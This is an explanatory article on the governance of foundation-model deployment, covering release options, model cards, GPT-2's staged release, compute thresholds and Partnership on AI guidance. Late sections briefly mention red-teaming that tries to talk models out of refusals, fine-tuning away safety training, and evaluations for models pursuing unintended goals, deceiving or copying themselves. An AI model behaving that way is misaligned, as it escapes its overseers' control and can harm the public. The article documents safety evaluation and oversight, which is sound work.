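# Governance recommendations for the safe deployment of large foundation models

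## What foundation models are and what deployment recommendations ask for

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence model that one organisation, the developer, trains on broad data and many others adapt to their own purposes. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Deploying a model means making it available for use, whether to the public or only to the developer's own staff. Since 2019, research institutes, standards agencies, governments and AI companies have published recommendations on deploying these models safely. The recommendations cover what developers should disclose, document and test before and after deployment. Legislators in the European Union and a few American states have turned some of them into law, but following much of the rest is still voluntary.

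### Why one fault can reach thousands of products

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for "any model that is trained on broad data" and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training mostly needs no human labelling. A program hides a word in a sentence, the model predicts the word, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to make a better guess more likely next time. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside the model that determine its output. GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion of them. The researchers chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and someone still has to adapt it to a task, either by training it further on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning) or by giving it written instructions.

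In European Union law, a foundation model is a "general-purpose AI model" and its developer is a "provider". A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

Companies used to train a separate model for each task, as *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (Clark, Danks and colleagues, 2023) explained for a US government advisory committee. A company would train one model on its own customer records to predict which customers would leave, and another to forecast sales. A flaw in the customer model did not spread to other models. A single language model can now summarise texts, translate them and sort them by topic, for any number of companies at once.

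Bommasani and colleagues called this reliance on a few shared models homogenization. Improvements and defects in a shared model both carry over to everything built on it. By 2021 developers were adapting nearly all leading language systems from a handful of models such as BERT, which Google also used in its search engine. If an odd string of words bypasses a model's safety training, a bank's chatbot, a tutoring app and a legal drafting tool built on that model may all share the weakness, though none of the three firms caused it or can inspect the training that did.

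A product does not automatically inherit the faults of its foundation model, because it contains more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that wraps several models in an interface, web access and content processing. A filter in that outer layer may catch a fault in the model underneath. Direct evidence is also more limited than the argument might suggest. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether shared components cause the same people to get bad outcomes from many different systems, and found that shared training data appeared to make this worse. But the paper presents systemic failure from a whole field's reliance on one or a few foundation models as a possibility, not as something already observed.

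A foundation model's abilities emerge from training rather than being designed one by one, and they sometimes surprise the people who trained it. Developers therefore have no ready list of what the model can do, which is a large part of why so many recommendations concern testing.

### Ways to deploy a model, and what the developer can take back

The way a developer releases a model affects how much it can do about faults discovered late. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the release options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open, using releases from 2018 to 2022.

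| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can still control | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only people inside the developer | Everything, including whether outsiders know the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | A widening circle of users, or smaller versions first | The timing of each stage, and whether the next one happens | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
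| Hosted | Users of the developer's own app or website | Filters, logs, user accounts, and withdrawal of the model | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Programmers whose software sends requests to the developer's servers | As for hosted access, plus limits on the volume of requests | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Anyone who obtains the weights | Licence terms and future versions, but not existing copies | Meta's OPT-175B |
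| Fully open | Anyone, with the training data and code as well | Almost nothing beyond publishing fixes that users may ignore | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program calls another. A company can use a "fully closed" model for its own research or coding long before any release. During this internal deployment, the developer keeps full control and outsiders have no view of the model.

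Giving access to limited partners is an option between internal use and public access. A developer can restrict a model to chosen testers or customers, which Solaiman calls gating, and can revoke a partner's access if the model is hosted. Gating is much less effective once partners have the weights, because they can share the file. Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering hosted access before the weights, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

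The main dividing line among release options is whether the weights can be downloaded. Bengio and colleagues describe the release of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify) as irreversible. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who saved the file can upload it again. Users can also remove the safety training by fine-tuning the model. A company that hosts a closed model can fix it for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

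There are good reasons to release weights anyway. Outside researchers can study the model closely, people with little money can build on it, and a hospital or law firm can run it without sending confidential data to another company. Much of the dispute is therefore about marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. A weakness of this measure, as Bengio and colleagues point out, is that a series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little.

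Hardware puts some limit on who can use a large open model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that even a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, at roughly $25,000 each. Eight chips cost about $200,000, not including servers. But this is a weak safety barrier, because people can rent the chips by the hour, and smaller models that imitate large ones can run on a personal computer, where nobody can easily monitor them.

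Most of the useful precautions for an open-weight model have to come before release, because advice to watch for misuse and suspend offenders works only if the developer runs the servers.

### Disclosure, documentation and evaluation

Recommendations differ considerably in detail, but nearly all ask developers to disclose information, keep records, or run tests.

Developers can disclose information about a model to the public, to customers or to a government. In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the Partnership on AI asks developers to publish a "key ingredient list", which can include the model's size, its architecture, the computing power used to build it and the approach to training data. It also asks them to tell companies that build on a model what its intended uses are and how to limit its risks. Incident reporting, another form of disclosure, means telling an authority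 or the public about serious harm or a dangerous failure involving a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the theft of a model's weights would count as such an incident.

Documentation is the record itself. Its best-known form is the model card, which is published with a model and describes the model's uses, limits, test results and safeguards. Developers often call it a system card when it also covers the surrounding product. Another form is the training-data summary, which EU law requires providers to make public. Documentation and disclosure overlap, but a developer can keep excellent records without disclosing them. EU law partly allows for this by letting regulators request technical documentation that the public never sees.

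Evaluation covers several exercises. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm, such as through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In red-teaming, testers search for harmful or unintended behaviour, for example by trying to talk the model out of its refusals. In an external audit, an outside party checks the developer's safety claims and procedures. Any of these exercises is usually called pre-deployment testing when it takes place before release, whether the developer, an outside evaluator or a government body conducts it.

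If a red team finds no problems, the model may still be unsafe. Bengio and colleagues note that results vary with who is on the team, how many attempts it makes and what tools the model can use. As of February 2026, they had also found no standardised external audits of whether companies were following their own safety frameworks.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of capability or risk to required safeguards and release decisions. It typically uses "if-then" rules, which are only as reliable as the tests that trigger them. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must tighten security and monitor use before going ahead.

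### Who makes recommendations, and what happens to a developer who ignores them

Universities and research institutes have supplied many of the ideas and most of the vocabulary. Multistakeholder bodies such as the Partnership on AI bring together companies, academics and civil society groups to agree on practices. Standards organisations write technical specifications. Governments issue advice through ministries and specialist agencies. These agencies include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the standards agency NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models. The G7 countries have a reporting framework. Developers write their own policies, and Solaiman warned early on that industry could use cooperative initiatives to argue for self-regulation, with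 no outside accountability.

Some official-looking documents make no recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, although more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it. Clark and colleagues put a similar disclaimer at the top of their FAQ.

The consequences of ignoring a recommendation depend on what kind it is. A developer that ignores **guidance**, such as the Partnership on AI's, faces no legal consequence. A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise, like the one 16 developers signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Breaking it may embarrass the company, but the promise itself carries no legal penalty. A **technical standard** is a detailed specification of how to do something, and a developer may normally disregard it too, unless a law or contract refers to it. The EU's AI Office,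 for instance, may consider a provider's use of recognised standards when it judges compliance, so a provider that doesn't use them may have to do more to show that it complies.

**Law** can compel providers to act. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order a provider to reduce risks or recall the model from the market. From 2 August 2026, it can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

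A document can fit more than one of these categories. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, but they explain how it will interpret the law when enforcing it. A developer that disregards them breaks no rule by doing so, but it is relying on a court to interpret the law differently.

### Training compute, and a worked example

Lawmakers who want heavier duties for the most powerful models need a dividing line that a developer can check. Several have drawn it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For many large language models the European Commission gives a simple approximation:

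C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

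Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold at which EU law presumes "systemic risk", and well under the 10^26 threshold in a US executive order that has since been revoked. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, which gives a range of about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds.

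The formula suits "dense" models like this one, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so P should count only those, as the developers did in *Thomson* (2026). They calculated 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for their larger model, far below the EU threshold. Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. In one European Commission example, 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation come to about 10^23 FLOP.

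The measure is appealing because it combines model size and data in one number, which a developer can estimate before training ends. The Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability, and its counting rules illustrate one reason. A developer that generates private synthetic training data must count the computation used to generate it, even for samples it discards. But if the developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, it need not count the computation used to train the large one. The small model can therefore be more capable than its total suggests.

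Training-compute thresholds also leave out computation at the time of use. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after initial training and from letting models work longer on each answer. The EU total includes refinement but not longer working time, because a model's training compute is the same whether it works on a problem for a second or an hour. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU threshold nor the former US one covers computation at the time of use.

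Regulators also have to take training compute figures largely on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical mechanism for verifying the training compute that developers report. The research organisation Epoch AI makes outside estimates, but when a company discloses too little, it has to work backwards from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which was too low but on the correct side of both thresholds. Many models are closer to a threshold than Llama 3.1 405B is. Around mid-2025, Epoch counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and listed another 22 that it thought were probably below but could not rule out.

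## Model cards, staged release and the first shared norms, 2018 to 2022

### Documentation for models and datasets

In the late 2010s, people who bought or downloaded a trained model usually learned little about where it worked and where it failed. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gave the example of commercial face recognition, whose errors became known only after companies had deployed it. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that such systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that the systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, a pattern that is easy to miss when accuracy is reported as a single score for everyone.

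Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a "model card" of one or two pages with each released model. It has nine parts:

1. Model details: who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, equipment and conditions across which performance may vary.
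4. Metrics: the performance measures and decision thresholds.
5. Evaluation data: the test datasets, why the developer chose them, and how it processed them.
6. Training data: the same information about the training datasets, if the developer can share it.
7. Quantitative analyses: results for each group, and for combinations of groups.
8. Ethical considerations.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

To show why combinations of traits such as race and gender matter, Mitchell and colleagues cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that because the company hired many women and many Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men in factories.

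The model card template did not require developers to reveal proprietary training techniques, and it allowed for cases where they could not describe the training data. The two sample cards covered a smile detector and a toxic-comment classifier, each built for a single task. A foundation model is harder to fit into the template because nobody can list all its uses or test it on every group for each use.

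*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. Machine learning had no standard way to document datasets, so users could easily train a model on data that didn't suit its purpose. The proposed datasheet has seven groups of questions, on motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The questions include how much the crowdworkers earned and whether the people in the data consented.

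Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read the datasheet's questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans, and opposed automating the answers for the same reason. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, so users still have to trust whoever wrote it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Model cards and datasheets help people use models and datasets that are already available, but in February 2019 OpenAI raised the question of whether to release a model at all. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. This was unusual in a field where, according to Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*,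 researchers routinely share such software and expect others to do so.

OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It was not sure its decision was right and called it an experiment. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

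At that point OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the next larger version of the model (MIT Technology Review, 2019).

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published a paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs for studying detection and bias, and gave partners the two larger models |
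| August | 774 million | Published early partner findings and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full weights and a tool for detecting the model's text |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size of GPT-2, how soon others were likely to replicate the model, and what uses OpenAI had already observed. Four institutions then studied the larger models. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute studied extremist uses, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection of generated text.

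OpenAI reported in August that, in one Cornell test, 72% of readers in one group found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. By November, Cornell had given the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. By this measure, the August release of the 774-million model was more consequential, since its score was 0.65 points above the previous size, compared with 0.19 for the full model.

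The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Their work showed that extremists could do this but gave no evidence that any had. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If a detector mislabels 5% of both human and machine text, and one post in 100 is machine-written, then in 10,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 human ones. About five of every six flags would be false.

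OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse" over the nine months. It saw people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but found no code, instructions or actual cases. This doesn't show whether the delay helped. The risk may have been small from the start, or misuse may have gone unnoticed because people ran the released versions on their own computers. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

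### The case against withholding GPT-2

Many language researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics reacted mostly negatively, and that some critics called the model nothing special and the secrecy a bid for publicity. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Facebook, jokingly asked whether people should stop making babies, since every new human could also spread fake news.

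The publicity around GPT-2 also drew criticism. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for giving a few journalists access to the full model instead of sharing it with the public, and quoted the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse". According to The Next Web, OpenAI said it had never meant to suggest that GPT-2 in particular was known to be dangerous. It said it wasn't sure the model was safe and was more concerned about text generators in general.

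Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, made the most developed argument for release. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that restricting access may be the only defence against a bomb, but that deception loses much of its power once people know about it. In his view, Photoshop did little damage because everyone knows that photos can be faked. He also found GPT-2's showcase text, a story about unicorns, incoherent because it gives the animals one horn in one place and four in another.

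The comparison with Photoshop is only partly convincing. Scepticism helps a reader judge one suspicious picture, but it is less useful to a website trying to find real customer reviews among thousands of generated ones. In a direct reply, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* disputed the common assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

Critics had a stronger argument when they said that withholding the model hurt research. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also worked at Nvidia, said the decision had "put academics at a big disadvantage", in an article that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted. Training such a model was expensive, and researchers who could not afford it needed the weights to check OpenAI's results or build on them. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. So withholding the model did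 little to stop well-funded groups and mostly affected people without money, including academics and small-time spammers.

Zhang accepted that a short delay might sometimes be sensible, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date. Other developers copied the staged approach. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, held back a large model, as did researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

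### Proposals for publication and release

OpenAI had asked the field to work out publication norms, and the Partnership on AI spent two years consulting researchers about them. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Researchers should report more in their papers, including likely consequences and the computing power used, and should discuss those consequences openly.
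- Research leaders should review possible harms early in a project, and praise staff who point them out.
- Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and should send risky papers to a separate panel with expertise beyond AI.

Reporting computing power serves safety as well as science because it indicates what a malicious group would need to build a similar model. The two kinds of conference review are separate because authors would stop admitting risks if reviewers rejected papers because of those risks.

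Conferences had some leverage because researchers need publications for jobs and grants. But a company can announce a model on its own website, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that research often bypasses peer review, and that the industry lacked established safety rules like aviation's for deploying products. It turned to deployment in its 2023 guidance.

Researchers at Stanford wanted outsiders to have a say in who gets access to a model. In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues had suggested a neutral board to choose the early testers in a staged release, because testers whom the developer picks may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, worked out a related plan in more detail. They divided a release decision into what to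 release, to whom, when and how, and proposed a review board that would work as follows:

1. A developer announces which models are available for study.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the access needed and how to manage the risks.
3. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, review it and make a recommendation.
4. The developer decides, and the wider community can see if it has gone against the recommendation.
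5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher access.

Liang and colleagues hoped that norms would grow out of many such cases. But the board would have covered only research access, not products, and could not have overruled a developer.

### How developers released their models, 2020 to 2022

From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, starting with a small private test, and did not publish the model's weights. It reviewed customers' intended uses and limited how much text they could generate. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3.

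OpenAI had worried mainly about political disinformation and had capped the length of outputs to prevent long misleading articles. Much of the misuse it found was of other kinds, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies, and a pilot study showed that the length limits had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI could discover this because requests went through its servers, but it published no breakdown of the cases, so outsiders could not check its numbers.

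In June 2022 OpenAI and two other companies that sold access to language models, Cohere and AI21 Labs, turned this kind of experience into joint advice. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) asks developers to:

- publish usage rules that prohibit harm such as spam and fraud, and enforce them with filters, rate limits, monitoring and approval of applications;
- evaluate models thoroughly, reduce harmful behaviour, and document remaining weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code;
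- seek views from people of varied backgrounds, disclose lessons about safety and misuse, and treat workers such as data labellers with respect.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft issued statements of support. The companies that published the advice hoped it would also suit open releases, though rate limits and monitoring work only for hosted models. The advice did not specify any test result that should stop a release. Percy Liang of Stanford welcomed it as a first step, but said the legitimacy of the process also mattered and more people outside industry should take part.

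Other developers preferred to share weights. In May 2022 Meta let anyone download smaller versions of its OPT model and offered the largest, with 175 billion parameters, to researchers who applied.

In July 2022, BigScience, an international research project led by Hugging Face, released its language model BLOOM for anyone to download. The licence banned certain uses, such as giving medical advice, and required people who adapted the model to pass on the restrictions. The licence belonged to a family called Responsible AI Licenses, which researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM had created to legally restrict harmful uses (VentureBeat, 2019). A model's owner can sue people who break such a licence, but has to find out who they are first.

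Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, after the leak that had cut short its staged release. The licence restricted use here too, but people could switch off the accompanying safety filter on their own machines. People have since used open models to make vast amounts of non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*

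In November 2022, Meta released the weights of Galactica, a language model for science, and put a demo online. Users soon showed that the model produced false but authoritative-sounding scientific text. Meta took the demo down after three days but could not recall the weights.

### Which norms lasted, and why nobody could enforce them

Model cards and datasheets caught on. Researchers have cited each proposal more than 2,000 times, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), and Hugging Face built model cards into its platform. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet. This uptake doesn't show that the documents are complete, and later researchers tried to score their completeness.

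Hosted access with usage rules also lasted, and so did releasing models to a small group of users first. The review board appears to have remained a proposal. The practices that lasted were mostly ones that suited developers anyway. *What's documented in AI?* found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads, and an API lets a company charge for a model as well as control its use. A review board would have taken up developers' time and limited their freedom to decide.

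Developers who ignored these norms faced criticism but no penalty. The Partnership on AI and Stanford had no authority over companies, and the 2022 deployment advice specified no consequences for a company that disregarded it. Developers also disagreed about what responsible release meant. OpenAI saw restricted access as a precaution, while BigScience saw openness as part of its project's purpose. A developer that held back a model could not stop a competitor from releasing a similar one.

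Competition also influenced decisions about openness. On 1 October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed the board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage similar releases and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in the court case *Musk v. Altman* (quoted in Willison, 2026). In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, but that not everyone at the company agreed (quoted in Willison, 2025).

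## Expert and multistakeholder recommendations, 2023 to 2024

At the end of 2022, developers had model cards, usage rules and a practice of releasing models in stages, but no agreed list of what to do before and after releasing a powerful model. Several groups tried to write one over the next year, after ChatGPT had made the subject a public concern. Some wrote voluntary guidance for companies, while others wanted governments to require safety testing or even licences.

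### How the Partnership on AI sorts models and releases

The Partnership on AI (2023) wrote one of the most detailed lists of recommendations. It released its guidance for public comment on 24 October, a week before the British government's AI safety summit.

Madhulika Srikumar, who led the Partnership's work on AI safety, ran the project with a working group of 15 people, herself included. Eight worked for Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, five came from research and policy organisations, and two were Partnership staff. People from more than 40 institutions contributed. Company staff know what a developer can realistically do, but they have little reason to propose anything their employers would find hard to accept. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union called the guidance a critical contribution and also said that updated regulation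 was urgently needed.

A developer starts by placing its model at one of three levels:

- **Specialised** models do one narrow task, such as generating music.
- **Advanced** models produce content that people struggle to tell from the real thing, could help with serious misuse, or work across many subjects. The examples include GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.
- **Frontier** models go well beyond the current state of the art, use far more computing power than is normal, show new abilities to learn by themselves, or can act directly in the real world.

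The frontier level depends mostly on what other models can do, so it shifts as the technology advances, but the criterion about real-world action is fixed. Few models met that criterion in 2023. AI agents have since become common, so a literal reading would now classify many fairly ordinary models as frontier.

The developer then picks a type of release. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers use the model. Under restricted access, people use it through an API or a hosted product, and under open access, the developer releases the weights. A research release demonstrates a technique that would need much more work before anyone could sell it.

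A model's level and release type determine which of 22 guidelines apply. Five guidelines concern research and development, six the period before release, four the period after it, and seven the effects on society, such as energy use and the pay of data workers. Each guideline has baseline practices as a suggested minimum, and most add recommended practices. For the security of a frontier model, the baseline includes testing whether outsiders could steal or manipulate it, and the recommended practices include paying people who report flaws.

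The Partnership on AI provides no checklist for one of the twelve combinations, a frontier model with open weights, so a developer that publishes the weights anyway gets no advice on how to do it carefully. Instead, the Partnership advises developers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access", and adds that open release may become viable once they have demonstrated adequate safeguards. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) summarised this as a recommendation against open release of the most capable models. That is fair for a first release, but the Partnership did not rule out a later one.

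### One frontier model under two kinds of release, and an open model

The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which the organisation reissued as a set of checklists in November 2024, varies its guidelines by type of model and release. The closed-development checklist has eight guidelines for a frontier model that only the company's own staff use, for example to write code. If the company later sells access through an API, all 22 guidelines apply. In the original version, 19 applied to an advanced model with open weights, such as one of Meta's Llama models.

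| | Frontier model, closed | Frontier model, restricted | Advanced model, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Forecast the model's abilities and start small | The same, plus a written plan for testing before research begins | No forecast or written plan |
| Outside testing | Independent red team | Independent red team, plus evaluators with enough access, computing power and time | Independent red team and evaluators |
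| Information for others | Red-team findings | "Key ingredients", test results and limits, with exceptions for dangerous details | "Key ingredients", test results and limits |
| Limits on use | None listed | Terms of use, identity checks, filters and rate limits | A licence banning harmful uses, and safeguards that are hard to remove |
| After release | None listed | Monitoring, incident reports, and rules for restricting, suspending or retiring the model | Monitoring of user feedback, incident reports, and rules for ending support |

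The checklist varies most in the guidelines that apply once people are using the model. For a model kept in-house, it does not include monitoring or incident reporting, even if hundreds of engineers rely on the model every day. The number of guidelines rises with the number of people who can access the model, which makes sense for harms such as fraud but not for theft of the weights or mistakes in the company's own software.

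The Partnership on AI wants the written plan, which it calls a "pre-systems card", before research begins, but only for restricted release. A company that starts with internal use and decides on a public product a year later has already missed that deadline. The Partnership's website has a different list for closed frontier models, which includes the card but makes independent red-teaming optional, so a company could satisfy one version and fall short of the other.

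For the open model, the hardest baseline practice is to build in safety features that users cannot easily remove. Nobody knew how to do this reliably, and in the 2024 version the Partnership on AI itself describes research on such features as being in "fairly early stages". The more practical advice is to fine-tune the model before release to undo its safety training, as a malicious user would, and then test how much harm it can do.

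None of the three lists specifies a test result that would rule out release. Where a threshold is needed, the developer generally sets it. Under one guideline on severe risks to jobs, for example, the developer consults experts and affected communities, then decides how severe a risk must be to warrant disclosure.

### The 2024 expansion to adapters, hosts and application developers

The 2023 version covered only the companies that train models. People who commented on it pointed out that others also affect safety, especially when the weights are public. On 11 April 2024, the Partnership and GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, held a workshop for 50 experts, described in *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* (Partnership on AI, 2024). *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), published in July,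 presents the results and lists 15 measures for open models. Ten aim to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. The Partnership included them in its November checklist for advanced open models.

Each measure has one or more actors with the main responsibility, and some have others in support.

**Model adapters** fine-tune existing models. Meditron, for example, is a medical model adapted from Llama. Adapters should add safeguards that suit the new use and try to keep the original developer's. They also share the work of testing the model and writing instructions for the next company that uses it.

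**Hosting services** such as Hugging Face let people download models or run them online. They should take reports of abuse, check whether a model's documentation is complete, and warn users who break the rules, suspend them or make their models harder to find. They should also directly monitor the use of models run on their own servers.

**Application developers** build the finished product. They should filter outputs, label AI-generated content, watch for misuse and cut off offenders.

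Srikumar and colleagues use sexual images made without the subject's consent to show how the duties complement one another. The original developer can keep such material out of the training data. An adapter can add a filter, and a host can remove models tuned to make these images. An application developer can detect attempts and give victims a way to report them, and social media companies can limit the spread of any images that are still made. Each step catches some cases that the others miss, and most can still work after a developer has lost control of the weights.

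Hosts have the most leverage of these three groups. They can suspend the account that uploaded a harmful model, but they have much less control over people who have already downloaded it. Reviewing models before they go online would be stricter but slow. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) reported about 1.6 million AI-related projects on its site. At ten minutes each, one person working full-time would need about 130 years to review them all. The Partnership suggests such review only for models that meet "specific criteria", which it does not define, and warns that the review could turn a neutral host into a publisher.

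Spreading responsibility also makes it easier to avoid. Srikumar and colleagues cite research suggesting that duties get overlooked when many companies are involved, yet they write that hosts "could", rather than "should", take many of the steps they list. They also acknowledge that nobody had yet specified the level of risk at which a developer should keep its weights private.

Partnership on AI offered its work to European officials as a model. In *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024), it urged the EU's AI Office, then drafting a code of practice, to match duties to the type of model and release and to consider actors other than the original developer.

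### Proposals for compulsory testing and oversight

Much of the advice on frontier models relies on dangerous-capability evaluations. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, gave these tests a central place in decisions about training, security and release. The paper argued that developers need to find out both what harm a model is capable of and whether it is inclined to cause it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) explains that tests of inclination, or "alignment evaluations", look for signs such as a model pursuing goals its users did not intend.

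Tests of a model's capabilities and tests of its inclinations matter in different situations. A model that can plan a cyberattack but always refuses may be safe behind an API but become dangerous if someone steals its weights and trains away the refusals. A model with harmful inclinations and little ability is not much of a threat yet, but its developer has good reason not to make it more capable. The conditions of use also matter, since a model can do more harm with internet access than without it.

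According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a team tested Google's Gemini models in 2024 for abilities in five areas, including cybersecurity, persuasion and deception, and spreading copies of themselves. *ANCHOR* calls such evaluations central to understanding catastrophic risk.

Shevlane's group mainly described what developers should find out. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, asked how a government could make them do it. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft alongside academics and policy researchers, and being listed did not mean endorsing every claim. They gave three reasons why frontier models need rules of their own:

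- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and the developer may not notice them.
- A developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model that many people use.
- Models spread quickly, so restrictions on the original may not hold for long.

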